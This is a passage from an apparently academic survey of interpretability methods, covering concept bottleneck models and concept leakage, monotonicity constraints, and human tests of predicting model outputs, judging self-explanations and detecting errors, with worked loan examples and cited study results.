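Restricting the model to the knee concepts adds little error because radiologists use the same concepts to decide the grade. The bird attributes leave out many of the visual cues that separate species. In general, adding a concept to the list cannot raise the lowest achievable error, since $f$ can ignore it, but removing one can.

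*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) includes a task that shows how much accuracy a model can lose when one concept is missing. The answer is "yes" if at least two of three independent concepts hold, and each holds half the time. A model given all three concepts is always right. With only two, it is right whenever they agree, which is half the time, and does no better than chance when they disagree. Its best possible accuracy is therefore 0.75, a loss of 0.25.

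Asking experts for a longer list is expensive, so some researchers have a language model write it. Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, used GPT-3 to propose concepts for 11 image datasets. With enough training data, their bottlenecks were about as accurate as simple classifiers built on an opaque network's features. Some methods also use CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to score the concepts in each image. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) points out that these scores are only as reliable as CLIP and may not reflect what a particular image shows.

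Another way to reduce the accuracy loss is to let the model use unnamed information alongside the concepts. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes models with extra, unlabelled units that reduce this loss, but part of each prediction then depends on information a reader can't name. According to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), accuracy can drop substantially when such a model has to rely on its bottleneck alone. The measured loss will therefore be smaller if the test allows the unlabelled units.

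### Concept leakage

Unnamed information can also pass through the named concepts, a problem called concept leakage. Most bottleneck models give $f$ a graded concept score such as 0.7 instead of a yes or no, and the exact value can carry information unrelated to the concept.

Suppose a lender's model has a single concept, "steady income", and that the full application file determines whether each of 100 applicants repays. Training produces these scores:

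| Steady income | Outcome | Applicants | Concept score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Repays | 40 | 0.9 |
| Yes | Defaults | 10 | 0.7 |
| No | Repays | 20 | 0.3 |
| No | Defaults | 30 | 0.1 |

Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, so the concept accuracy is perfect. With the concept alone, the best rule is to predict repayment for applicants with a steady income and default for the rest, which is right for 40 + 30 = 70 of the 100 applicants. But $f$ can learn that 0.9 and 0.3 mean repayment while 0.7 and 0.1 mean default, and get all 100 right. The lender would report a legibility cost of zero, when the true cost of restricting the model to the named concept is 0.30. A loan officer who read 0.7 as "fairly sure that the income is steady" would also misunderstand why the model rejected the applicant.

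Mahinpei and colleagues produced the same effect with artificial data. A network given only the true concepts was 74.5% accurate, one given predicted concept scores was 95.9% accurate, and one given the original inputs was 99.3% accurate. Judged by the predicted scores, the bottleneck appears to lower accuracy by only 3.4 points, but restricting the network to the true concepts lowers it by 24.8.

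Joint training did not cause this leakage, because the first step had finished training before the second began. A graded score reflects how far a case lies from the boundary between having the concept and not having it, so it preserves some information about where the input lies in the data. A more extreme experiment used only the concepts "is a four" and "is a five", on a set of handwritten digits with every four and five removed. The true answer to both was always no, so the true answers could not help tell odd digits from even ones. The graded scores still predicted odd or even with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

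### Tests for leakage

The quickest check is to round the scores to yes or no and measure accuracy again. In the loan example, accuracy falls from 1.00 to 0.70. But rounding does not guarantee that the concepts mean anything. Mahinpei and colleagues also defined 100 meaningless concepts by cutting through the pixel data at random. Graded scores on these concepts predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 92% accuracy, and rounded scores did so with 78% accuracy.

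Another check is to replace the predicted concepts with the true ones. If accuracy falls, $f$ was relying on something in the scores other than the concepts. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) compared two models that both had a concept accuracy and an output accuracy of 1.000 on images of simple shapes. Given the true concepts, one did as well as a second step trained on them from scratch, while the other did 67 percentage points worse. A model can pass this check and still have leakage, especially if it was given corrected concepts during training.

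Parisini and colleagues also measure leakage directly, using mutual information $I$, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For concept $i$, with true value $c_i$ and predicted score $\hat{c}_i$, the concepts-task leakage is

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat{c}_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

where $H(y)$ is the total uncertainty about the outcome. In the loan example, the true concept removes 13% of that uncertainty and the score removes all of it, so the leakage is 0.87. A companion measure does the same for what concepts reveal about one another. Across eight datasets, the correlation between concepts-task leakage and the loss of accuracy under true concepts ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

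*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a measure that doesn't require estimating mutual information. It starts with the concepts least related to the outcome and compares how well the predicted and true concept values predict the outcome.

A model can have a low leakage score without using its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed both of Parisini and colleagues' measures for four types of concept model. One type scored almost zero because it predicts the label from the image rather than from the concepts.

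### What the bird models use

Much of the evidence that concept bottlenecks lose little accuracy comes from the CUB bird photographs. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of the accuracy on this dataset the concepts can explain.

The problem starts with the labels, because Koh and colleagues gave every photograph of a species the same 112 labels, decided by majority vote to reduce noise. A photograph can so be labelled with a leg colour even when the legs are hidden, and a network that recognises the species can predict every label correctly without detecting any of the concepts. The species labels agreed with the original annotations of individual photographs in only about 82% of cases.

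When Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on those original annotations, the best one identified 37.5% of the birds. Published accuracies for widely used concept models exceed 70%. The named concepts might support higher accuracy than 37.5%, because a single online worker annotated each photograph and made mistakes. But if 37.5% is roughly the most they can support, the cost relative to the best network of Koh and colleagues is about 0.46, not 0.037.

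Rounding the scores does not expose this problem. With species labels, rounding lowered the accuracy obtainable from a standard bottleneck's scores only from 69.0% to 68.5%, since even a list of yes-or-no answers can identify a species. Saralajew and colleagues therefore restricted each concept score to a small patch of the image, and the accuracy obtainable from the scores fell from 72% to 43%. Some of that drop occurred because small patches also made the concepts harder to recognise, but most of the information about species had come from outside the patch.

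Even the restricted model's strongest response was near the correct part of the bird for only 18% of body concepts, compared with 80% of head concepts, because the model used the head to infer the rest of the bird. In another model, which represents each concept by a list of numbers as well as a score, blurring the relevant part of the bird lowered the concept's score by only 0.034 on average but changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. A reader who watched the scores would have missed the reason for these changes.

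Saralajew and colleagues argue that researchers should find out where leaked information comes from before crediting a model's accuracy to the concepts. They do not want to remove all leakage, because a model with an incomplete vocabulary may need the extra information to predict well.

### How many concepts people can use

A vocabulary can also contain too many concepts for its readers. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 125 online participants who knew little about machine learning. Each saw ten photographs of scenes and had to say which of four scene types a model had predicted.

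Three groups received explanations as weighted sums of concepts, the form many bottlenecks use for their second step. Participants in these groups ticked the concepts they could see in the photograph, and the interface added up the score for each scene type. A fourth group saw ten example images for each scene type instead of concepts.

| Explanation | Median time per photograph | Concepts present that people recognised | Model outputs predicted correctly |
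|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

The researchers used only photographs for which the correct concepts led to the model's output, so anyone who ticked every concept correctly would have scored 100%. People made errors because they failed to see concepts or saw ones that were not there.

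Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use no more than 32 concepts. The evidence for that limit is mostly what participants preferred. When they chose between explanations with 4 to 64 concepts and could see the accuracy of each, 82% picked 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% picked 64. Going from 8 to 32 concepts made people slower and less accurate at recognising the concepts, but hardly changed how well they predicted the model's output. If readers had 30 seconds per photograph, the typical reader would have time to get through 16 concepts but not 32.

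The study also compared how easily a network learns the concepts and the categories they are supposed to explain. On a precision score adjusted for how common each item is, the median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scene types. For the birds, it was 2.3% for the attributes and 65.9% for the species. "Bathroom" was easier to learn than "toilet", "shower" or "bathtub". A network that recognizes bathrooms more easily than bathtubs is probably not using bathtubs to recognize them. These scores come from simple classifiers built on one network's features, so a better network might narrow the gap.

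### Concept bottlenecks in language models

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, added a concept bottleneck to models that classify texts such as film reviews and news articles. They used ChatGPT to generate 208 to 476 concepts per dataset and a separate model to score each text by its similarity to each concept. The resulting classifiers were 4.5 to 5 percentage points less accurate than an ordinary one on three of the four datasets, and the gap was 0.9 points on the fourth.

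A correction to the training scores then closed almost all of the gap, leaving the bottleneck at most 0.6 points behind and slightly ahead on two datasets. ChatGPT had written a separate list of concepts for each category, and the correction sets a concept's score to zero when the text belongs to another category. For example, a negative review that praises the acting gets zero for "great acting" if that concept is on the positive list. This removes some scoring errors, but it also trains the concept units to encode the category itself, much as the species labels did with the birds. The uncorrected gap of up to 5 points may therefore be a better estimate of the performance lost by using named concepts.

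Bottlenecks have since reached models that write text. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced a language model with eight billion parameters that can trace its output to concepts. The company's technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describes a library of more than 33,000 named concepts. Just before the output layer, the model splits its internal state into three parts:

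$$\bar{h} = \text{named concepts} + \text{unnamed concepts} + \text{remainder}$$

The score of each possible next word is then an exact sum of contributions from the three parts.

On seven benchmarks, the model averaged 51.6%, while six open models of similar size averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. The six had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so the difference in scores does not isolate the effect of the concept layer. Guide Labs made a better comparison by training smaller models with and without the layer. The layer slightly changed the rate at which the models improved with more computing power, and the company found no penalty that grew with scale.

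In both comparisons, the model is allowed to use unnamed information. Guide Labs reports that 88% of the total size of the contributions comes from concepts, but that figure combines named and unnamed concepts. None of its four interpretability measures compares the information in the predicted concepts with that in the true ones, as a leakage test would. It is still unknown how much performance a language model would lose by relying on named concepts alone.

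In a small trial, eight people rated how well different names fitted the words associated with 34 concepts. The machine-written names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by people.

### Monotone effects

A monotonicity constraint lets a model use any input but fixes the direction of its effect. A model $f$ is monotone increasing in input $j$ if raising that input never lowers the output while all the other inputs stay the same:

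$$x'_j \ge x_j \;\text{ and }\; x'_i = x_i \text{ for all } i \ne j \quad\Rightarrow\quad f(x') \ge f(x)$$

A decreasing effect reverses the last inequality. For example, a lender might require that a higher income never raises an applicant's predicted risk.

In an additive model, the condition holds exactly when the curve for that input never falls. For a straight line, the coefficient cannot be negative. If the curve is a series of steps, an algorithm can replace neighbouring steps that are in the wrong order with a single step at their average.

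A tree can break monotonicity even when the two sides of a split are in the right order on average, because later splits can reverse the order for some applicants. A common solution is to pick a value between the outputs of the two branches. All later outputs in the lower-valued branch must then stay below that value, and all later outputs in the higher-valued branch must stay above it. A sum of monotone trees is also monotone, so the method works for large collections of trees.

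A lattice model stores an output for each corner of a grid and interpolates between these outputs. *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables* (2015) proves that such a model is monotone exactly when the outputs at every pair of neighbouring corners are in the right order. A model with two grid points for each of $D$ inputs has $2^D$ stored values and $D \times 2^{D-1}$ pairs to check, so ten inputs give 1,024 values and 5,120 pairs.

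### When monotonicity is free

Requiring a monotone effect does not reduce accuracy if the best model already satisfies the constraint. With limited data, it can improve predictions for new cases. Suppose the true repayment rates in three equally large income bands are 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90, but a small sample gives 0.82, 0.80 and 0.90. The first two are in the wrong order, so a monotone model replaces both with their average, 0.81. The total squared distance from the true rates falls from 0.0029 to 0.0017. If the true rates are in order, averaging out-of-order estimates this way never increases this distance.

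If the true relation changes direction, more data will not remove the error caused by requiring a monotone effect. With true repayment rates of 0.80, 0.90 and 0.80 in three successive bands, the best increasing model predicts 0.80, 0.85 and 0.85. This error appears in only some performance measures. The probabilities are wrong in two bands, but a classifier that predicts repayment above 0.5 gives the same answers as before.

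A constraint that seems obvious can also be wrong once the model includes other inputs. In the example by Bertsimas and colleagues, the best model for predicting a child's age has a negative coefficient for weight, because among children of the same height the heavier ones tend to be younger. Requiring that a higher weight never lower the predicted age seems reasonable, since heavier children are usually older, but it would force that coefficient to zero and add as much error as limiting the model to one coefficient.

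### Direction without size

A monotone model can be far too large to work through by hand, like the full loan equation of Lumadjeng and colleagues, which has 42 fitted exponents. Any fixed power of a positive number moves in only one direction as the number grows, so the equation is monotone in every input when the inputs are positive. If the legibility test is "monotone in every input" and the lender accepts the fitted directions, the full equation passes and the legibility cost is zero. The team that allowed no fitted exponents reported a cost of 0.244 on the same loans.

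Someone who knows only the direction of each input's effect can answer counterfactual questions about whether raising one input would raise or lower the predicted risk, but not about how much. If an applicant's predicted risk is 0.25 and the lender's limit is 0.20, an applicant who knows that a higher income lowers the risk still cannot tell whether an extra 5,000 a year would be enough. If the applicant's debt also rises, the two effects oppose each other, and the applicant cannot predict even the direction of the change without calculating both.

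## Testing whether people can predict a model

Prediction tests directly measure what readers can do with a model, which a computer can't determine by counting the model's parts or checking that its effects are monotone. Readers study the model, or an explanation of it, and then predict its outputs. The score $S$ is the share they get right.

In forward simulation, readers predict a model's output for a new input, while in counterfactual prediction the input is an edited version of one whose output they have already seen. For example, a reader who knows that a model rejected an applicant with an income of 40,000 predicts whether it would accept the same person with an income of 50,000.

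Some researchers still use Doshi-Velez and Kim's version, in which readers make the edit themselves. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), for example, readers change one attribute to get a different prediction. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, supplied the edits and asked readers to predict the output, because this is easier to do on a large scale. It is also easier to score, because guessing between two possible outputs is right half the time on average, while the chance that a random edit changes the output varies from case to case. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses supplied edits to compare two kinds of explanation for language models.

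### Running the test

Testers must first choose separate cases for explaining the model and for having readers predict its output, because an explanation often reveals the output. LIME, for instance, explains a single prediction by fitting a small linear model to the large model's behaviour around that case, and the fitted weights add up to a predicted output. A reader who sees the weights next to the test question can copy the answer. Hase and Bansal list three earlier studies that used the same cases for both purposes. In the counterfactual test, the explanation can stay on screen because it covers the original input and the question is about the edited one.

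Readers may also answer from what they already know about the subject. In *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2014) recommend a subject that all readers know equally well, and they chose classifying animals. Other researchers use artificial data, which removes the problem because nobody has prior knowledge of it. However, the results are a poorer guide to how specialists will do on a real task, where their knowledge will help or mislead them.

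Readers then need training, or the test will partly measure how quickly they learn the format. In the forward test, Hase and Bansal showed each reader 16 examples with the correct labels and the model's outputs. Readers could not look back at the examples while predicting, and some had trouble remembering what they had learned, so their scores also depended on memory. Piltaver and colleagues start each task with a practice question on another subject because people answer the first few questions slowly. They limit the number of questions because people tire, and they vary the order so that each question appears equally often in each position.

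During the test, readers must not see the model's output or learn whether their last prediction was right. They also need to know that they are predicting the model's output, not the right answer. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) made this clear by asking participants to guess the answers of a "robot".

Readers should have to answer every question, because if they can skip some, an explanation that covers very few cases can look excellent. Suppose an explanation gives readers the right answer in 10% of cases and doesn't help with the rest. Readers who skip the rest score 100%, while readers who have to guess between two answers score 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.5 = 55% on average.

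The tester also has to balance the answers. Suppose a loan model is right about 90% of applicants. A loan officer who knows nothing about the model but always judges applicants correctly will predict 90% of its outputs. Hase and Bansal prevented this by choosing equal numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. On such a test the loan officer scores 50%, and so does someone who always answers "accept". In their counterfactual test, half the edits changed the output, so repeating the original output also scored 50%. Hong and Roth call such repetition anchoring. But balancing by correctness means the model is wrong about half the test cases, so the score no longer measures the share of outputs readers would predict correctly in everyday use.

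People learn a good deal about a model from examples alone, so a score above 50% doesn't show that an explanation helped. Before seeing any explanations, Hase and Bansal's readers predicted 62.7% of outputs correctly on one dataset and 70.7% on the other. A test therefore needs a comparison without explanations. Hase and Bansal tested the same people before and after they saw explanations, which controls for differences in ability. But readers answered the same questions twice, so practice may account for part of any improvement. A separate group that goes through both rounds without explanations would measure the effect of practice.

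The score also has to allow for guessing. If readers either know an answer or guess evenly among the options, the share of answers they know is

$$\frac{\text{share correct} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

In the experiment by Ramaswamy and colleagues, readers with eight-concept explanations picked the right one of four scene types 64.8% of the time, which is a score of 0.53 after correcting for guessing. The same accuracy on yes-or-no questions would score only 0.30. A tester also needs enough questions to score individual readers. On 20 yes-or-no questions, someone who guesses gets 14 or more right about 6% of the time, and 16 or more about 0.6% of the time.

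### Five kinds of explanation

Hase and Bansal used these controls to test which explanations help people predict a model. They asked 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics to predict the outputs of two neural networks. One network labels film reviews as positive or negative, and the other uses personal records to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year.

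Besides LIME, the readers used three kinds of explanation and a composite of all four. Anchor gives a rule, and the model is very likely to produce the same output whenever the rule holds. The decision-boundary method gives a series of edits that would change the output. The prototype model classifies an input by finding the most similar of its stored examples and shows that example to the reader.

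The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of correct predictions once readers had the explanations. The first two columns of results combine both tests, and the last two combine both datasets.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | Forward simulation | Counterfactual prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 | +11.25 | +5.70 | +5.25 |
| Anchor | +1.71 | +5.01 | +0.86 | +5.66 |
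| Decision boundary | −1.93 | +5.27 | −0.92 | +2.48 |
| Prototype | +3.68 | +1.68 | −2.64 | +9.53 |
| Composite | +3.80 | +0.33 | −2.07 | +7.36 |

Only two of the 20 changes are statistically significant: LIME's on the income records and the prototype model's on counterfactual prediction. At the usual 5% level, about one in 20 would reach significance by chance if no explanation helped. The study was also too small to rule out useful gains in the other 18, since the margins of error are 8 to 13 points.

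The network labelled a sentence from one of the film reviews positive, and Anchor's rule was that the output is positive if the sentence contains "bittersweet". The edit replaced several words, including "bittersweet" with "teary", so the rule no longer applied and gave readers no basis for predicting the new label. The network labelled the edited sentence negative, and only 7 of 13 responses, across all the kinds of explanation, predicted this.

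Unlike LIME, Anchor and the decision-boundary method, the prototype model replaces the original network, so adopting it can lower accuracy. Its accuracy was 80.64% on the film reviews, compared with 80.93% for the network, and 81.90% on the income records, compared with 83.49%. A team that required an improvement in forward simulation would reject the prototype model, but a team that accepted it because of its counterfactual result would report that legibility lowered accuracy by 0.29 percentage points on the reviews and 1.59 points on the incomes.

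Readers also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. On the income records, the composite had the second-highest average rating, 5.10, although it raised accuracy by only 0.33 points. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that readers predicted better with the explanations they rated more highly.

### Working through a model by hand

Readers can also predict a model's output from the model itself. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 online participants to work through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network. A logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Participants saw the tree as a diagram and the other two models as worksheets with a blank for every multiplication and sum.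 The network's worksheet had one page per layer.

After working out one output, participants saw the same input with one value changed and had to give the new output. For the regression and the network, their earlier calculations stayed on screen, but the screen had no blanks for new calculations. Half the edits changed the output, as in the design by Hase and Bansal.

All three models learned from artificial data simple enough for each to reach 100% accuracy. Slack and colleagues analysed the answers of the 930 participants who both passed an attention check and said they had tried to answer correctly.

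| Model | Forward simulation | Counterfactual prediction | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77.1% | 77.3% | 63.9% |
| Logistic regression | 63.7% | 62.3% | 45.7% |
| Neural network | 59.8% | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

In forward simulation, the difference between the regression and the network was not statistically significant. The two worksheets were very similar, and someone who can multiply and add can complete either without knowing how the model behaves. Counterfactual prediction separated the two models better. Participants still did clearly better than chance with the regression, but their answers for the network were statistically indistinguishable from guesses.

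The network also took longer to simulate than the other models, sometimes more than 30 minutes. For all three models, participants answered the counterfactual question much faster than the first one. Slack and colleagues take this as a sign that participants reasoned from their earlier work instead of repeating the whole calculation.

If the threshold is 70% correct in forward simulation, only the tree passes. It is as accurate as the best model, so the legibility cost is 1.00 − 1.00 = 0. If the threshold is 80%, no model passes and the cost is undefined. The cost at the 70% threshold is zero because the data are easy. On a harder task, the tree might be less accurate than the network, and the same readers and threshold would then give a positive cost.

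Slack and colleagues call a model locally interpretable if people do significantly better than chance on both tests, so the tree and the regression qualify. But significance depends on the number of readers as well as on the model. With 930 readers, a score of 63.7% is far above chance. With 30 readers, 19 correct answers would be about the same share, and a group of guessers would do at least that well one time in ten. A tester who uses this threshold can make more models pass by recruiting more people.

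The study also tested a structural proxy, the number of operations a computer performs to produce one output. For each question on a path through a tree, the computer performs three operations: it looks up a value, checks whether it has reached a leaf and makes the comparison. The leaf adds two more. In one tree, an input that reaches its leaf after five questions needs 17 operations, and one that takes ten questions needs 32. The operation count scores each input separately, which fits a test in which readers work through one case at a time. Counting leaves would give the whole tree one score.

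Slack and colleagues' participants took longer as the number of operations rose, but their accuracy clearly fell only for the trees. In a separate study of rule sets, Lage and colleagues likewise found that complexity slowed readers without clearly making them less accurate. Participants in Slack and colleagues' study consistently failed on the largest networks, which needed more than 100 operations. No regression or tree in that study needed as many, so the length of the calculation, the type of model, or both could explain the failures.

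### The same classifier in another format

A model's score can also depend on how it is presented. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility of Decision Table, Tree and Rule*, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) gave inexperienced users classifiers in four formats: trees, ordinary if-then rules, oblique rules, whose conditions combine several inputs, and decision tables, which set out combinations of conditions and their outcomes in a grid. Users answered more accurately, faster and more confidently with tables than with any other format, and found them the easiest to use.

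The choice of format can therefore change the legibility cost. Suppose the most accurate loan classifier available has an accuracy of 0.90, and readers correctly predict 75% of its outputs from a tree and 85% from an equivalent table. The threshold for passing is 80%, and the best other model that passes has an accuracy of 0.87. If the lender presents the classifier as a tree, it fails and the legibility cost is 0.03. As a table, it passes and the cost is zero, even though every applicant gets the same decision. Testers should therefore try more than one format for models that narrowly fail before reporting a cost.

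The advantage of tables may not hold for large classifiers. A full table doubles in size with each additional yes-or-no condition, unless some entries can be merged. In the experiment by Huysmans and colleagues, people answered more slowly, less accurately and less confidently when the classifiers were larger.

According to Piltaver and colleagues' account of the experiment, users also found it considerably harder to answer logical questions, such as whether a statement about the classifier was true, than to classify a new case. Testing forward simulation alone may therefore overestimate how well an auditor could check general statements about a model. But the experiment gave only limited support to the idea that different formats suit different kinds of question.

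### Language models' explanations of themselves

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a language model's explanation of its own answer helps people predict its answers to related questions. Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can. Readers will then expect it to answer that penguins can fly. The explanation passes the test if the model gives that answer, even though penguins can't fly.

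In one of their examples, GPT-4 said it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca and explained that people in a mostly Muslim country seldom eat pork. Readers would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 said pork belly is not hard to find there. The explanation was coherent and factually correct, but it misled readers about the model.

Chen and colleagues had language models write ten related questions for each explanation on a set of factual questions. Readers then decided whether the explanation implied an answer to each related question, and they could use common knowledge to fill gaps. To qualify, readers had to answer at least nine of 11 exam questions correctly. For example, the explanation "omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that pigs can use chopsticks, because pigs are omnivores. The explanation "omnivores can eat meat" implies nothing about whether pigs can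 use chopsticks, so readers set that question aside.

Let $C^*$ be the set of questions that readers can answer from the explanation, $h(x')$ their prediction for question $x'$, and $o(x')$ the model's actual answer. Precision is the share of predictions that match:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{number of } x' \in C^* \text{ with } h(x') = o(x')}{|C^*|}$$

If readers can answer six of ten questions and five of their predictions match, precision is 5/6, or 0.83. Because readers may skip questions, an explanation can achieve high precision while covering very little. Chen and colleagues therefore also measure generality, which is higher when the questions in $C^*$ differ more from one another:

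$$\text{generality} = 1 - \text{average similarity between two questions in } C^*$$

One way to measure the similarity of two questions is to divide the number of words they share by the number of distinct words across the two, ignoring common ones such as "is" and "in". "Is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca?" and "Is it hard to find pepperoni in Casablanca?" share three of the six remaining words, so their similarity is 0.5. If $C^*$ contained only these two questions, generality would also be 0.5. An explanation that helped readers with questions about other foods and other cities would score higher.

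On the factual questions, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. Both models are several generations old, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones. Precision was almost uncorrelated with generality and with how plausible people found the explanations. Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore not make its answers easier to predict.

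Readers might also have reached a precision close to 80% by ignoring the explanations and giving the true answers, since the models answered 75.9% of the original questions correctly. Chen and colleagues did not measure how well people predict without any explanation. They did show that the explanations influenced predictions, because precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2% when they made a model justify the answer it had not chosen.

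Hong and Roth added that comparison by having participants predict answers to edited versions of 50 questions, first without and then with GPT-4's explanation. The explanations improved their predictions. When language models made the predictions instead of people, how much the explanations helped depended strongly on the kind of edit. One edit changes "all birds" to "some birds", while another adds context, such as that the animal in a question about pets is a large wild tiger. If the added context already makes the answer easier to predict, an explanation can't improve predictions as much. Two research groups could therefore reach different conclusions about the same explanations by editing the questions differently.

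### Predicting without knowing the rule

Using these tests to measure understanding assumes that people who predict a model well know how it works. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined this assumption with 200 online participants, who saw curves that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. There was no AI. The researchers set the rule themselves, adding a peak to a random line for class A and a valley for class B. The line already had random peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants relied on a highlighted region to find the added one. The highlighting did not reveal the class.

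Baer and colleagues divided participants into four groups and varied the correctness of the highlighting, meaning how much of it overlapped with the peak or valley that determined the class. Participants practiced on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the class of 20 more without feedback. Afterwards, the researchers asked them to describe the pattern the AI used.

| Correctness of highlighting | Mean accuracy of predictions | Participants who named the rule |
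|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.690 | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 0.625 | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 0.544 | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 0.525 | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% correctness than at 100%, and about the same at 70% and 55%. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, since the data are compatible with both no difference and a drop of almost 15 points. So researchers who rank explanation methods by a computed correctness score can't assume that a slightly higher score will help readers.

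The means don't show how sharply participants differed. With fully correct highlighting, 23 of the 51 participants (45%) got at least 16 of the 20 curves (80%) right, while many of the others did little better than guessing. With highlighting that was 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 right. Whether a model passes the test can therefore depend on how the tester combines the scores. Fully correct highlighting narrowly fails if the threshold is a mean accuracy of 0.70, but passes if the threshold is that 40% of readers must get at least 80% right.

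Of the 23 participants who predicted best, only 12 could name the rule, while 9 named a wrong one and 2 reported no pattern. Wrong answers across the study included the curve's overall trend and the position of the highlighting. Neither was related to the class, so anyone relying on them alone would have scored about 50%. The successful participants who gave such answers had probably learned more than they could put into words, such as which shapes under the highlighting went with which class. Some answers were also hard to judge, and the two researchers who coded the answers initially disagreed about 27 of the 200.

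Knowing the rule did not guarantee good predictions either. With 85% correct highlighting, nine of the 17 participants who named the rule got fewer than 16 curves right.

Participants' ratings of their own understanding were a poor substitute for both measures. With fully correct highlighting, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 40% at 70% correctness and 37% at 55%. Yet nobody in the 55% group predicted more than 15 curves correctly, and only two of the 48 could name the rule. Ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy when the highlighting was fully correct, and in most cases hardly at all when it was not.

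A high prediction score is good evidence that readers can predict a model's outputs on similar cases, but not that they can state its rule. Prediction may be enough for someone who only needs to know what a model will do next. A lender that must give applicants a reason needs staff who can state the rule correctly, and should test for that separately.

Readers may also predict well from a wrong rule, because many inputs in real data are correlated. If a loan model uses income but readers believe it uses home ownership, their predictions will often be right, since people with higher incomes are more likely to own their homes. The tester can expose the mistake by including high-income renters and low-income homeowners.

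## Testing whether people can find errors

Someone who can predict everything a loan model will output can also predict its mistakes, but may not recognise them as mistakes. In an error-detection test, readers see both right and wrong outputs and say which ones are wrong. The tester has to know which outputs are wrong, so the test works for maths problems with an answer key or for summaries of documents the tester has, but not for questions that nobody can answer yet.

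### Hits and false alarms

The wrong outputs can be the model's own mistakes or errors the tester plants. Readers will meet the model's own mistakes in practice, but an accurate model makes few. Planting errors lets the tester choose their number and kind. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial test of how well people work with an AI assistant. In one format, candidates check a draft the assistant has written. The model refused when the developers told it to state a falsehood, so a program inserts the errors afterwards. It adds statements the source does not support and omits information, both common errors in machine-written summaries.

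The tester has to record both hits (wrong outputs the reader flags) and false alarms (correct outputs the reader flags), because a reader who flags everything catches every error. For the same reason, Peh and colleagues place true but surprising statements beside the errors.

Suppose a lender asks two loan officers to check 100 machine-written summaries of application files, 50 of which contain an error.

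| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong summaries flagged | 40 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| Right summaries flagged | 10 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Hit rate $H$ | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| False-alarm rate $F$ | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Sensitivity $d'$ | 1.68 | 2.11 |
| Criterion $c$ | 0 | 0.70 |

The last two rows come from signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones from the habit of accepting or flagging:

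$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

Here $z$ converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so 0.50 becomes 0 and 0.84 becomes about 1. A sensitivity of zero means the reader flags right and wrong outputs equally often. A positive criterion means the reader tends to accept outputs.

Officer B is better than A at telling correct summaries from incorrect ones but flags fewer summaries. If B kept the same sensitivity but had a criterion of zero, B would catch about 85% of the errors and flag about 15% of the correct summaries, both better than A's rates.

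The two officers' accuracy is equal only because half the summaries are wrong. Suppose they then check 1,000 summaries, of which 100 are wrong, and their hit and false-alarm rates stay the same. Officer A catches 80 errors and flags 180 correct summaries, so A's accuracy is still 80%. Officer B catches 64 errors and flags 36 correct summaries, so B's accuracy rises to 92.8%.

The lender may still prefer A if a missed error is very expensive. Peh and colleagues give the rule for the best point at which to start flagging:

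$$\beta^* = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{\text{value of accepting a right output} + \text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{value of a hit} + \text{cost of a miss}}$$

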